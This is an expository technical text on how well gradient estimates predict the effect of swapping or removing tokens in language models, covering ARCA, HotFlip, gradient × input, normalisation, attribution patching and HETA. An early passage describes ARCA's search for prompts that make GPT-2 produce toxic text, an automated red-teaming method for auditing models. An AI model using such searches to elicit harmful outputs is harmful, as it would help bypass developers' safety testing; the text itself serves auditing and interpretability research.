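AutoPrompt takes its gradient at whichever token currently occupies the position. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, took it at several random tokens and averaged the results. Their method, ARCA, searches for prompts that cause a model to produce a specified kind of output, so that developers can find bad behaviour before they release a model. To update one position in a prompt, it does the following:

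1. Put 32 random tokens in the position, one at a time, and compute the gradient for each resulting text.
2. Average the 32 gradients and score every vocabulary token by its embedding dotted with the average.
3. Run the model with each of the 32 highest-scoring tokens, and keep the best.

To see where the score comes from, let v_j be one of the random tokens and g_j the gradient with v_j in place. The first-order estimate of the output with token v there is F(v_j) + (E_v − E_vj) · g_j. Only the part E_v · g_j depends on v. Averaging over k random tokens and dropping everything that is the same for all candidates leaves

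score(v) = E_v · (g_1 + … + g_k) / k

Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging gradients makes the ranking depend less on the peculiarities of any one gradient. They also conjecture that it fits the function better across the whole vocabulary, since a first-order estimate gets worse with distance from the point where it was made. Averaging can help only where the slope varies between tokens, so it would change nothing for the logit in the film classifier, where the slope is 4 at all three words.

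In one test, ARCA and AutoPrompt searched for prompts that the model would complete with the exact words of toxic comments from an online dataset. For three-token comments and a version of GPT-2 with 762 million parameters, ARCA succeeded in 58% of attempts and AutoPrompt in 29%. These figures exclude comments for which no run of any method found a prompt. Both methods ran the model on 32 candidates per update and had the same limit on the number of updates. The gap was smaller in a second test, where the target was the name of a US senator. ARCA succeeded in 72% of those attempts and AutoPrompt in 58%.

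Because the outputs were fixed in these tests, Jones and colleagues attribute the improvement to averaging. The results support averaging as a search technique, but they did not test either of the two conjectured reasons separately. Random starting points might also help by producing candidate tokens that the search would otherwise have missed.

ARCA can also choose the output tokens together with the prompt, and here the ordinary gradient leaves out part of a swap's effect. Suppose F is the log probability that a language model assigns to "good" after "The film was". Replacing "good" with "bad" changes F because F now uses a different entry in the model's list of next-word probabilities. But the model computes that list from "The film was" alone, so the calculation doesn't use the last word's embedding, and the gradient there is zero. For an output token in the middle of a sentence, the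 gradient includes the token's effect on the probabilities of later words but omits the change in the token's own probability.

ARCA computes this missing part exactly. One forward pass gives the probability of every vocabulary token at that position, and ARCA adds the logarithm of each token's probability to the first-order estimate of the rest. When Jones and colleagues searched for harmless-looking prompts with toxic completions, without fixing the completion in advance, ARCA found examples reliably, while AutoPrompt, which lacks the extra term, never found one that met their conditions.

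### Combining the gradient with other ways to propose tokens

Cardoso and colleagues found the swap estimate noisy in their experiments. They designed ADAPT, their search for prompts that activate a chosen feature, not to depend on the gradient alone. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a language model's internal activations into a few active directions from a large set. Each direction ideally corresponds to one recognisable pattern, such as mentions of magnets.

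ADAPT first builds several groups of short texts without using gradients. It adds tokens to which the language model assigns high probability and keeps the texts that activate the feature most. It then improves these texts over 25 rounds. Each round randomly uses one of two sources of replacement tokens, either the 512 tokens with the best gradient estimates or the language model's predictions for that position. ADAPT runs every candidate text through the model before deciding which to keep, and it preserves the best text from each group so that the search doesn't settle too early on variations of a single idea.

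ADAPT reached a higher activation than a plain gradient-guided search on 70.4% of 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, and beat a gradient-free beam search on 84.0%. The two simpler methods tended to fail on different features. The gradient-guided search did better in the model's early layers, and the gradient-free search had a slight advantage in the last ones.

The result of a search also depends on its starting text and on random choices made along the way. Cardoso and colleagues ran the plain gradient-guided search several times from the same prompt, varying only the random choices. The best and worst final activations typically differed by 20% of the strongest activation they had for that feature from ordinary text. Starting from a passage written by a language model gave better results than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons.

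## Estimating the effect of removing a token

A simple way to find out how much a word matters is to remove it and see how the output changes. The swap formula does not cover this directly, because it needs the embedding of an incoming token and a removal has no incoming token. The model must still receive something, and researchers use three different kinds of removal:

- Deletion takes the token out and closes the gap. "The film was very good" becomes "The film was good", and the model receives one vector fewer.
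- Occlusion by a zero vector keeps the position but sets every number in the embedding to zero.
- Occlusion by a neutral token keeps the position and puts a real vocabulary token there. It can be the mask token, which marks a hidden word when models like BERT are trained, or the padding token, which fills unused positions.

### Estimates for the two kinds of occlusion

Let x be the token's embedding and r the vector that takes its place. The effect of the removal is the output with the token minus the output without it. If the function is locally linear, this is

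F(x) − F(r) ≈ g · (x − r)

When r = 0, the right-hand side is g · x, the common score called gradient × input. This score therefore estimates the effect of replacing the token's embedding with the zero vector. When r is the mask token's embedding, the estimate is g · (x − E_mask), which is the swap formula with its sign reversed.

In the film classifier, "good" has s = 1 and the slope is 4, so gradient × input is 4, which is exactly how far the logit falls if s becomes 0. If we add a mask token with s = 0.2, the estimated fall from replacing "good" with it is 4 × (1 − 0.2) = 3.2, which is also exact. The classifier has no output for a review without a last word, so we can't use it to measure the effect of deleting the word.

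The two estimates differ by g · E_mask, and g varies between positions, so they can rank words differently. Moving every embedding by the same vector changes x but not x − E_mask, so only the zero-vector estimate depends on the arbitrary origin of the embedding space. Also, usually no token has the zero vector as its embedding.

In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) used both gradient × input and zeroing on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two models that predict the next word. They describe gradient methods as approximating what zeroing measures directly, though zeroing needs a separate run for each token. They also applied both methods to the difference between the model's outputs for two candidate words. After "Can you stop the dog from", this shows why the model prefers "barking" to "crying", and "dog" counts in favour of "barking". When they explained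 "barking" on its own, gradient × input usually gave the highest score to the word just before the predicted word.

Removing one word at a time can miss the effect of a phrase. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) therefore score a word by removing each run of N neighbouring words that contains it and averaging the changes in the model's output. A gradient from the original text can't capture the joint effect of a phrase, because its estimate for zeroing "not bad" is the sum of its estimates for "not" and "bad".

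A mask token is a real input, but a classifier may still handle it poorly. According to Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, models are usually pretrained with only 12% or 15% of tokens masked, and may lose the ability to handle masks during fine-tuning. They therefore mask a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, in half of the fine-tuning examples. In their tests of RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets, scores from masking tokens identified important tokens more reliably than gradient scores did. But the tests masked the tokens that each method ranked highest and measured how much the model's performance fell, which favours methods that measure the effect of masking.

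Another option is to average over plausible replacements. In *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, the thesis that disputes the use of gradients for text, David Harbecke draws 100 replacements for each word from a language model and averages the classifier's outputs. He does not use a gradient for this, but the first-order estimate would need only one dot product per position,

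g · (x − Σ_v w_v E_v)

where w_v is the probability of replacement v. For the review "good film, but very glum.", deleting "good" lowers the probability of a positive verdict by 0.98. With averaged replacements, no word in the review has an effect above 0.57, partly because many of the words that could replace "good" also lead to a positive verdict.

### Deletion moves every later token

Deletion has no single replacement vector. HotFlip, the attack that swaps characters, handles it by treating the text as a row of slots. If we delete the token in slot i, slot i receives the token from slot i + 1, slot i + 1 receives the one from slot i + 2, and so on, until the last slot receives padding. Let t_j be the token originally in slot j of n slots, and let t_(n+1) stand for padding. Adding up the swap estimates gives

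predicted change = Σ_(j=i)^n (∂F/∂h_(j, t_(j+1)) − ∂F/∂h_(j, t_j)) = Σ_(j=i)^n (E_(t_(j+1)) − E_(t_j)) · g_j

where g_j is the embedding gradient at slot j. Ebrahimi and colleagues print the matching formula for insertion, in which the characters move right, and describe deletion as the same process with the characters moving left. Their classifier gave each word a fixed number of slots, so the shift stopped at the end of the word. Deleting the "o" from "actor" takes two swaps, in which "r" replaces "o" and padding replaces "r".

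HotFlip compares edits by dividing each one's total predicted effect by √(2N), where N is the number of swaps in the edit. The divisor is the length of a vector with N entries of −1 and N of +1. A deletion that takes two swaps and has a predicted effect of 3 scores 1.5, while a single swap with a predicted effect of 2.5 scores 1.77, so HotFlip would choose the swap. In the attacks on news articles, about 80% of the chosen edits were single swaps, and deletions outnumbered insertions by two to one.

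The errors of the individual swaps add up in this sum. There is a further error because the swaps happen together:

real change = Σ_j (estimate_j + error_j) + interaction

Here error_j is the error for swap j made alone, and the interaction is whatever the separate changes fail to account for. It can be large even when every separate estimate is perfect. Suppose a classifier looks for "good" in the last two slots of a review and has the logit

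F = 4(s₁ + s₂ − s₁s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are 1 for "good" and 0 for "very" or padding. The logit is therefore 4 if "good" is in either slot or both. For "very good", the slope is 0 in the first slot and 4 in the second.

| Edit | Slots afterwards | Real change | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" replaces "very" | good, good | 0 | 0 |
| Padding replaces "good" | very, padding | −4 | −4 |
| Delete "very" (both swaps) | good, padding | 0 | −4 |

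Both single-swap estimates are exact, but their sum predicts that deleting "very" will lower the logit by 4, when the deletion has no effect. The gradient doesn't capture that "good" would be just as useful one slot earlier. Deleting the first token of a 1,000-token text would take 1,000 swaps, many of which could interact in this way. We could recompute the gradient after every swap, but running the model once on the shortened text would take much less compute.

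We can also describe deletion by following the tokens instead of the slots. In a model that adds a position vector to each embedding, moving a token from place j to place j − 1 changes its input by P_(j−1) − P_j, where P_j is the vector for place j. We can use the gradient to estimate the effect of each of these changes. Many current models, including the Llama family, instead use rotary position encoding, which rotates certain vectors inside each attention step by an angle that depends on position, so the attention between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. In these models, a deletion moves each token before the gap one place closer to each token after it but doesn't change the remaining tokens' embeddings, so their embedding gradients have no term for the shift. We can still use the slot formula, but it treats the deletion as replacing most of the text.

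Deleting a token also removes it from the attention step, but setting its embedding to zero leaves it there. In a simple attention step without bias terms, a zero vector gets a score of 0. If three other tokens also have scores of 0, each of the four receives a quarter of the attention, and the zero vector adds nothing to the output. If the token were deleted, the other three would receive a third each. So even an exact measurement of the effect of zeroing the embedding can differ from the effect of deleting the token.

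### Normalisation and the size of the input

Gradient × input has another problem in models that normalise their embeddings. BERT adds three vectors at each position: the token embedding x, a position vector p, and a segment vector q that marks which of two text passages the token belongs to. It then applies layer normalisation to the sum, u = x + p + q. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of u's entries from each entry and divides the result by √(Var + ε), where Var is the variance of the entries and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

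If we ignore ε, multiplying u by a positive number c has no effect on the normalised vector, and so none on the output:

F(cu) = F(u)

The derivative of both sides with respect to c, at c = 1, is

g · u = 0

The gradient is thus perpendicular to the summed vector, however important the token is. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that when ε is included, gradient × input, summed over the vector's entries, equals its value after the normalisation multiplied by ε/(ε + Var). With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, this factor is about 0.00001. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves that, for a single vector, the sum before the normalisation approaches zero as ε does.

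Replacing the whole sum with zeros can still have an effect even though this score is near zero. With the same numbers, shrinking u to 1% of its size leaves the normalised vector at about 95% of its former length. Almost all of the change happens in the last 1% of the way to zero, and the gradient at u doesn't reflect it.

The score for the token embedding alone needn't be zero. Since u is a plain sum, the gradient with respect to x is the same g, and therefore

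g · x ≈ −g · (p + q)

The token's score is approximately the negative of the score for its position and segment vectors. So, to first order, shrinking the token's vector in the sum has the same effect as enlarging the other two vectors.

Suppose the vectors are two-dimensional and there is no segment vector. Let the token vector be (3, 0) and the position vector (0, 4), so that u = (3, 4), with length 5. A simple network divides u by its length and multiplies the first coordinate of the result by 10, which gives F = 6. The gradient of F with respect to u is (1.28, −0.96), and its dot product with u is 0.

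| Part set to zero | Real effect | Gradient × input | Gradient × input with the length held at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token (3, 0) | 6 | 3.84 | 6 |
| Position (0, 4) | −4 | −3.84 | 0 |

The last column uses a remedy proposed by Ali and colleagues, who treat the normalising factor and the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. Their aim is completeness, and the scores here do sum to the output, 6. But the scores no longer come from the model's true gradient, so there is no general reason to expect them to predict the effect of removing something. In this example, the token's score is exactly right, but the position vector's score does not reflect that removing the vector would raise the output by 4.

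*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) applies the same remedy to components inside a transformer. When a component's contribution disappears, normalisation amplifies the others. The ordinary gradient includes this compensation, which lowers the component's score, and the paper treats the lower score as an underestimate. That is reasonable for measuring a component's direct contribution, but actually removing the component also triggers the compensation, so an estimate of the effect of removal should include it.

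Mehri and colleagues tested similar corrections on image transformers by hiding the patches that each method ranked as most influential. On a measure where random rankings scored 26.9, the corrections raised the score of gradient × input only from 37.0 to 38.1, averaged over four datasets. They raised the score of a method that combines scores from every layer from 48.1 to 62.8. Correcting the normalisation may therefore do little for a score taken only at the input, though these results come from images.

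The result g · u ≈ 0 does not carry over to models such as GPT-2 and Llama, which do not normalise the input vector. Each step in these models computes an update from a normalised copy of the vector and adds it to the unnormalised original. Doubling an embedding therefore makes it larger relative to the updates, which can change the output. The final normalisation does not undo this, because it rescales only the accumulated total. In a model that normalised each token embedding on its own, gradient × input would be close to zero for every token. The mask estimate, g · (x − E_mask), could still distinguish between tokens, because the mask embedding generally points in a different direction from x.

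### Comparisons with real removals

Harbecke's thesis also compares gradient scores with real removals, a comparison he and Christoph Alt first published in 2020. They used versions of RoBERTa trained for three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and judging whether sentences are grammatical. They scored every word in each text with several methods, including deleting the word and replacing it with the token for unknown words. For each text, they calculated the correlation between each pair of methods across the words, then averaged these correlations over the texts.

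| Scores compared | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion and unknown token | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Gradient × input and deletion | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Gradient × input and unknown token | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Size of the gradient and deletion | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients and deletion | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

Gradient × input was practically unrelated to the effect of either deleting a token or replacing it with the unknown token. Part of the reason may be that it estimates the effect of replacement by a zero vector, which Harbecke and Alt did not test. But the two kinds of removal they did test agreed fairly well on the first two tasks, so a good estimate of a third kind might be expected to agree with them at least somewhat.

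Harbecke suggests that gradient methods may fail to capture the discrete nature of text. This can't be the whole explanation, because integrated gradients also use gradients at vectors that don't correspond to any text, and they agreed much better with deletion.

Normalisation is another possible cause, since RoBERTa normalises its summed embeddings as BERT does. In the review "good film, but very glum.", the absolute values of the gradient's entries added up to as much as 35 for a single word, yet no word had an absolute gradient × input score above 0.041. A gradient nearly perpendicular to the input would produce this pattern. But unrelated vectors with hundreds of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular anyway, and Harbecke does not say whether the gradient was taken before or after normalisation.

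*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the estimate with a neutral token to train language models. The method starts from a process reward model, which scores each step of a written solution to a problem. It defines a token's influence on a step's reward as the change in reward when the padding token replaces that token. Measuring this change directly would take a separate run for every token, so the method estimates it as g · (x − E_pad). Each token then receives the reward for its step plus a bonus or penalty proportional to the absolute value of its estimate.

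They tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaging its accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks. Rewarding only correct final answers gave 48.0%, adding the same step reward to every token in a step gave 50.6%, and redistributing that reward with the estimates gave 53.8%. The choice of replacement mattered:

| Replacement in the estimate | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8% |
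| Mean of all vocabulary embeddings | 52.5% |
| Zero vector | 51.4% |
| Token that ends a response | 50.3% |

Wu and colleagues explain that the end-of-response token is closely tied to whether a solution is complete, so inserting it adds information instead of removing it. They also suggest that the zero vector and the mean may make the estimate less reliable because neither appeared in the reward model's training. The worst replacement gave slightly lower accuracy than the plain step reward, so the estimates affect what the model learns.

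However, Wu and colleagues report no comparison between the estimates and the exact substitutions. Better training results are only indirect evidence that the estimates are accurate, since a rough ranking of tokens might be enough to help. They call the scores potentially noisy, and keeping the scores' signs lowered the average accuracy to 52.6%. They suggest that the positive and negative terms within a step may be out of balance, but wrong signs in the estimates could also have contributed to the drop. Checking the estimates directly would take little compute, since it needs only one extra forward pass of the reward model for each token in a sample.

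## Why the slope can mispredict a swap

The estimates for swaps and removals all assume local linearity, which we can now state exactly. Let x be the old token's embedding, Δ the vector from it to the new token's embedding, and g the embedding gradient at x. The output is linear along the swap if

F(x + tΔ) = F(x) + t (g · Δ) for every t from 0 to 1

where t is the fraction of the distance covered. At t = 1, the right-hand side is the old output plus the swap estimate. If the output bends away from this line, the estimate is usually wrong, although it can still be right by luck if the output returns to the line by t = 1.

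### The size of the error

When F has continuous second derivatives, Taylor's theorem gives the exact change:

F(x + Δ) − F(x) = g · Δ + ½ Δᵀ H(ξ) Δ

The first term on the right is the first-order estimate, and the second is the remainder it leaves out. H is the Hessian, a d-by-d table whose entry H_jk is the rate at which the j-th entry of the gradient changes as the k-th coordinate of the embedding increases. The expression ΔᵀHΔ is the sum of H_jk Δ_j Δ_k over all j and k. The point ξ lies between the two embeddings, but the theorem doesn't specify where.

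We can therefore limit the error without knowing ξ:

|error| ≤ ½ M |Δ|²

Here |Δ| is the distance between the two embeddings, and M is the largest absolute curvature in any direction at any point between them.

Because the distance is squared, halving the step divides this limit by four. In most uses of calculus, one can therefore take a step small enough to make the error negligible. In the film classifier, raising s from 1 to 1.01 changes the probability of "favourable" by the predicted amount, with an error of about 2%. But a swap can't be made smaller, because the vocabulary fixes its distance. Even swapping "good" for the nearest word, "fine", takes a step 50 times as long as the one from 1 to 1.01.

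In the informal ModernBERT experiment described earlier, the output reached its target when the vector for "bark" had moved only about a third as far as a swap to "neigh" would move it, although the other vectors moved too. If the output can change this much over part of that distance, its slope may not stay the same over the full swap.

Some tokens also have closer neighbours than others. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) took a version of BERT trained to judge film reviews, replaced tokens with their nearest neighbours in the vocabulary by cosine similarity, and measured how far the embeddings moved. Rarer tokens tended to move farther. If the curvature is similar, the slope is therefore more likely to mispredict the effect of swapping a rare word, even for its closest replacement. Conti and colleagues note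 that rare words often matter more to a sentence's meaning.

Distance alone doesn't determine the error. If a developer doubled every embedding and had the network halve them as its first step, the outputs would stay the same. The distances would double, the curvature would fall to a quarter, and the limit on the error would not change. Comparing raw distances between two models therefore doesn't reveal which model's estimates are better.

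### Right order, wrong sizes

The film classifier's estimates were exact when F was the logit, 4s, but they are much worse when F is the probability, sigmoid(4s), or its logarithm. All the estimates in this table use the slope at "good".

| Output | "bad" replaces "good": predicted | Real | "fine" replaces "good": predicted | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −8 | −8 | −2 | −2 |
| Probability | −0.141 | −0.964 | −0.035 | −0.101 |
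| Log probability | −0.144 | −4.000 | −0.036 | −0.109 |

The slope of the probability at "good" is 4 × 0.982 × 0.018 = 0.0707. It is small because the probability is already close to 1, where the curve is nearly flat. The curve is steepest at s = 0, which lies between "good" and "bad". The slope therefore underestimates the change in probability by a factor of almost seven for a swap to "bad" and almost three for a swap to "fine".

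Between "good" and "bad", the largest curvature of the probability is 1.54 and the distance is 2, so the limit on the error is ½ × 1.54 × 2² = 3.08. The actual error is 0.82. The limit is correct but useless here, since a probability can't change by more than 1.

Still, the estimates for the probability rank the two swaps correctly. That is enough for a search like HotFlip's, but not for reporting how many percentage points a word contributed.

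The estimates can't put swaps in the wrong order in this example, because the embedding has one relevant coordinate and the probability always rises with it. In general, we can be sure of the order of two swaps only if their estimates differ by more than the sum of their possible errors. For the altered film classifier from earlier, which gave the same answers as the original but had a slope of −4 at "good", the estimates have the wrong signs and the wrong order. The estimated changes in the logit are +8 for "bad" and +2 for "fine", while the real changes are −8 and −2.

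### Where a transformer bends

Swap estimates can be inexact because several steps in a transformer are nonlinear. A network that only multiplied its inputs by fixed weights and added the results would have no curvature, and every estimate would be exact.

The output softmax is the easiest to deal with, because we can differentiate a logit instead of a probability. In *AtP*, a study of gradient estimates inside language models, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note that the difference between two logits may suit such estimates better than a log probability does. They still used log probabilities, because a logit difference depends on the choice of second token, which may be arbitrary when a text has several plausible continuations. We can also estimate the change in the logit and then apply the final function exactly. In the film classifier, replacing "good" with "bad" gives an estimated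 logit of 4 − 8 = −4, and sigmoid(−4) is 0.018, the correct probability.

The attention step contains another softmax. Each position has a query vector, and every position it can draw on has a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of a query and a key gives a score, the softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the step outputs the weighted sum of the values. With two positions to draw on, the weight on the first is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. If the difference is 6, the weight is 0.998 and its slope is about 0.0025. If a swap then lowers the difference to −2, the weight falls by 0.878, but the slope predicts a fall of only 0.020.

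Attention also multiplies quantities that depend on the same token. Suppose a swap lowers a token's weight from 0.8 to 0.2 and one entry of its value vector from 5 to 1. The token's contribution to that entry of the output falls from 4 to 0.2, a change of −3.8. A first-order estimate adds the effect of each change made alone, which gives 5 × (−0.6) + 0.8 × (−4) = −6.2. The estimate is off by 2.4, the product of the two changes. This error would remain even if the softmax were linear.

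Activation functions cause bends in the steps that transform each position separately. The simplest, ReLU, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. It has a kink at zero, where it has no derivative, so the remainder formula doesn't apply to a swap that crosses the kink. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2). At (0, 0), the output and both slopes are zero, so the gradient predicts no effect from any change, yet raising x₁ to 2.1 raises the output to 0.1. The paper uses the example to argue for adding other measures to the gradient, including second derivatives. But the second derivatives at (0, 0) are also zero, so the Hessian there would miss the effect too.

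Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size, and the swap changes that measure. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the output was 6 with the token vector (3, 0). Replacing that vector with (−3, 0) lowers the output to −6, a change of −12, but the gradient predicts a change of only −7.68.

A token swap can pass through all of these steps in every layer. When Conti and colleagues followed their small swaps through BERT, the distance between the internal vectors for the original and edited texts generally grew from layer to layer, except at the last one. This shows that a small step at the input may not stay small, though it doesn't measure curvature.

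### The same estimate inside the network

Much of the evidence about these errors comes from research on the internals of language models. To find out which parts of a model produce a behaviour, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on one prompt, replace a single internal value or vector, called an activation, with its value on a second prompt, and observe how the output changes. This measures the effect of the replacement exactly, but every activation needs its own forward pass. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model.

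Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda described in 2022, estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If n is the activation on the first prompt and n′ is its value on the second, then

predicted change = (n′ − n) · ∂F/∂n

This is the swap formula applied to an internal vector. Suppose the two prompts differ in a single token, and let n be the embedding at that position. Then n′ − n is E_b − E_a, which gives the formula HotFlip uses, and the exact experiment, activation patching, is the token swap.

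Kramár and colleagues compared the estimates with exact patching in Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one pair of prompts, the model had to complete "City: Barcelona, Country:", and the replacement activations came from the same prompt with Beijing and China. Some activations with large real effects ranked far down the list by estimated effect. Queries and keys were especially common among these, and many could change an attention weight considerably. This suggests saturated attention, in which a weight is so close to 0 or 1 that its slope is nearly zero.

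Their remedy replaces the estimate with an exact calculation for the one step that causes the problem:

1. Put the new query or key into the attention step and compute the softmax again, which gives the real change in the attention weights.
2. Multiply that change by the gradient of the output with respect to the weights.

In the two-token example, the second step would use the real fall of 0.878 instead of the predicted 0.020. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes. For the attention activations in the Barcelona prompt, this step accounted for most of the improvement in the rankings.

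This remedy is harder to apply to a token swap. Patching one query directly changes only that query's attention weights. Swapping a token changes its query and key in every head of the first layer, and then the queries and keys in later layers. Computing all the affected softmaxes exactly would amount to running the model on the new text.

Kramár and colleagues also found errors that come from cancellation. An activation can affect the output directly and also indirectly, through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the total is 1. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, at −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value. A slight nonlinearity somewhere in the network is enough to cause this error.

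They reduce the problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, which interrupts the cancellation, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes an extra backward pass for each layer. It raised the ranks of the neurons the original method had most underestimated. Two of the three neurons they highlight had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as one would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation doesn't fit that case.

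Attribution patching still found the important activations with less total computation than the other methods they tested. They use it to make a shortlist that they then check exactly, as HotFlip's successors do with the swap estimate. Because the shortlist may miss important activations, they also patch random groups of the remaining ones and calculate an upper confidence limit on the largest effect among them. The same check would work for token swaps, provided the effects of the swaps in a group roughly add up.

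These results may overstate how well the estimate works for embeddings, because the tests covered individual neurons and the vectors of single attention heads. Nanda suggests that the estimate may be less accurate for larger components, such as the whole vector that passes from one layer to the next, because patching them makes a bigger change. A token swap also makes this kind of larger change, because it replaces the entire input vector at a position.

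### Taking normalisation out of GPT-2

Nanda called layer normalisation "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for attribution patching, because the slope is zero when a patch points along the existing vector. If normalisation were the main source of error, removing it should improve the estimates.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this on GPT-2. Instead of dividing each vector by its own standard deviation, they divided by a constant, which makes the step linear. Doing this everywhere at once ruins the model, so they converted one normalisation step at a time and continued training in between. The final GPT-2 Small had a loss of 3.08 on held-out web text, compared with 3.01 for a control model that had the same amount of extra training but kept its normalisation.

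They then compared attribution patching with exact patching on 480 prompts of a standard form, in which two people go somewhere, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the recipient. They patched the whole vector at one position at a time, just before each of the model's 12 blocks. For each block, they summed the absolute errors over all positions in the control model and subtracted the same sum for the model without normalisation. A positive result would mean that removing normalisation had made attribution patching more accurate. The average was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across the blocks, so removing normalisation made no clear difference.

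The patch before the first block is a real token swap, because the vector there is the token's embedding plus a position vector. The prompts were aligned so that names occupied the same positions, so the position vectors cancel in the subtraction, leaving only the difference between the two tokens' embeddings. An average over 12 blocks could hide a change at the first one, but Baroni and colleagues report that attribution patching gave very similar results across the layers in all three models they compared, including the original GPT-2. That gives no reason to think swap estimates became more accurate.

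Direct logit attribution, which was also tested on these models, estimates how much a component adds to a logit without going through later components. It treats the final normalisation as linear. In the original GPT-2 Small, its average error for attention heads was 49% of the average size of the real effects. Without normalisation, the error was zero because the direct path was linear. A swapped token also affects the output through attention and activation functions, and Baroni and colleagues conclude that these nonlinearities probably limit attribution patching.

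The experiment is weaker evidence about the original model, because the extra training may have changed the remaining parts. In GPT-2 Medium, for instance, the version without normalisation made more confident predictions than the original, which suggests that the rest of the network also changed. If the other steps became more curved to compensate for the missing normalisation, their errors could have replaced those that normalisation used to cause. The test also used only one kind of prompt.

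### Several edits at once

Suppose we make several edits to a text, with Δ_i as the change in the embedding at position i. As with deletion, the sum of the separate estimates leaves out any interaction between the edits. Pramanik and colleagues derive the exact error for masking a group of tokens, and the same formula holds for any group of edits. It is the remainder from before, with all the changes joined into one long vector. We can split it into two parts:

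error = ½ Σ_i Δ_iᵀ H_ii Δ_i + ½ Σ_(i≠j) Δ_iᵀ H_ij Δ_j

H_ii describes how the gradient at position i changes with the embedding at that position, and H_ij describes how it changes with the embedding at another position, j. In "not bad", for example, the slope at "bad" depends on whether "not" is present. The second sum contains all such effects between positions, and estimates made from the original gradient omit them.

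We can check the formula on the previous section's classifier, which detects "good" in the last two slots of a review. Its logit is 4(s₁ + s₂ − s₁s₂), so H₁₁ and H₂₂ are zero and H₁₂ and H₂₁ are −4. Deleting "very" from "very good" raises s₁ by 1 and lowers s₂ by 1. The first sum is zero, and the second part of the error is ½ × (4 + 4) = 4. Adding this to the estimate of −4 gives the real effect, 0.

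The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of edits. Ten edits form 45 pairs. Deleting the first token of a 1,000-token text, when represented as 1,000 swaps, involves 499,500. The total error doesn't necessarily grow at the same rate, because many pairs may barely interact and positive and negative terms can cancel. But estimates that are accurate for single swaps may still be inaccurate for a rewritten sentence.

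Pramanik and colleagues also claim a lower limit on the error of ½μ|Δ|², where μ is the smallest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian. The eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, and the claim holds only if they all have the same sign. In the two-slot classifier they are 4 and −4, so μ is 4, and the claimed minimum error for replacing "very" with "good" is 2. The actual error is zero, because the logit is linear in s₁ when s₂ is fixed. The slope can therefore predict particular swaps exactly even when the function is strongly curved.

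The proposed method, HETA, scores each token by combining three measurements. The first is the size of the Hessian entries for the token's embedding, estimated by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors. The second is how much the model's next-word probabilities change when the token is masked. HETA adds these two with equal weights, then multiplies the sum by the third, a measure of how much information attention carries from the token to the predicted word.

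The HETA paper compares HETA with nine other methods on several language models. One measure, Soft-NC, is how far the output distribution shifts when the input is disturbed according to a method's scores. With the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, on a set of long-range word associations, HETA scored 10.3 and integrated gradients scored 1.87. A second measure is higher when a method's scores fall on the sentence containing the answer to a question. HETA scored 4.80 on it and integrated gradients scored −0.34. The labels for this measure came from GPT-4o and GPT-5. Its published definition is hard to reconcile with the results, because scores that are never negative and sum to 1 can't produce a value above 1.

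Even if these results hold, they don't show that second derivatives correct a swap estimate. HETA's scores contain no first-order term, have no sign and don't depend on a particular replacement, so they can't predict a swap's effect. They also include an exact measurement of the effect of masking, which alone could explain much of HETA's advantage over methods that use only gradients. Pramanik and colleagues report that performance fell when they removed any of the scores' three parts, which suggests that the Hessian contributes to the rankings.

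The Hessian also means the method requires a lot of computation. For ten tokens in Llama 3 70B, it would have 81,920 rows and columns, or about 6.7 billion entries. Pramanik and colleagues never build the full Hessian, and for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 they compute second derivatives only in the last six layers. Correcting the estimate for one swap takes much less computation, because calculating ½ΔᵀHΔ at the original text requires only the product of the Hessian and a single vector, Δ.

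## How well the estimates match real swaps

The upper bound on a swap estimate's error is usually far too loose to show how large the error is. To measure the error, we have to make real swaps, run the model on each changed text and compare the results with the estimates.

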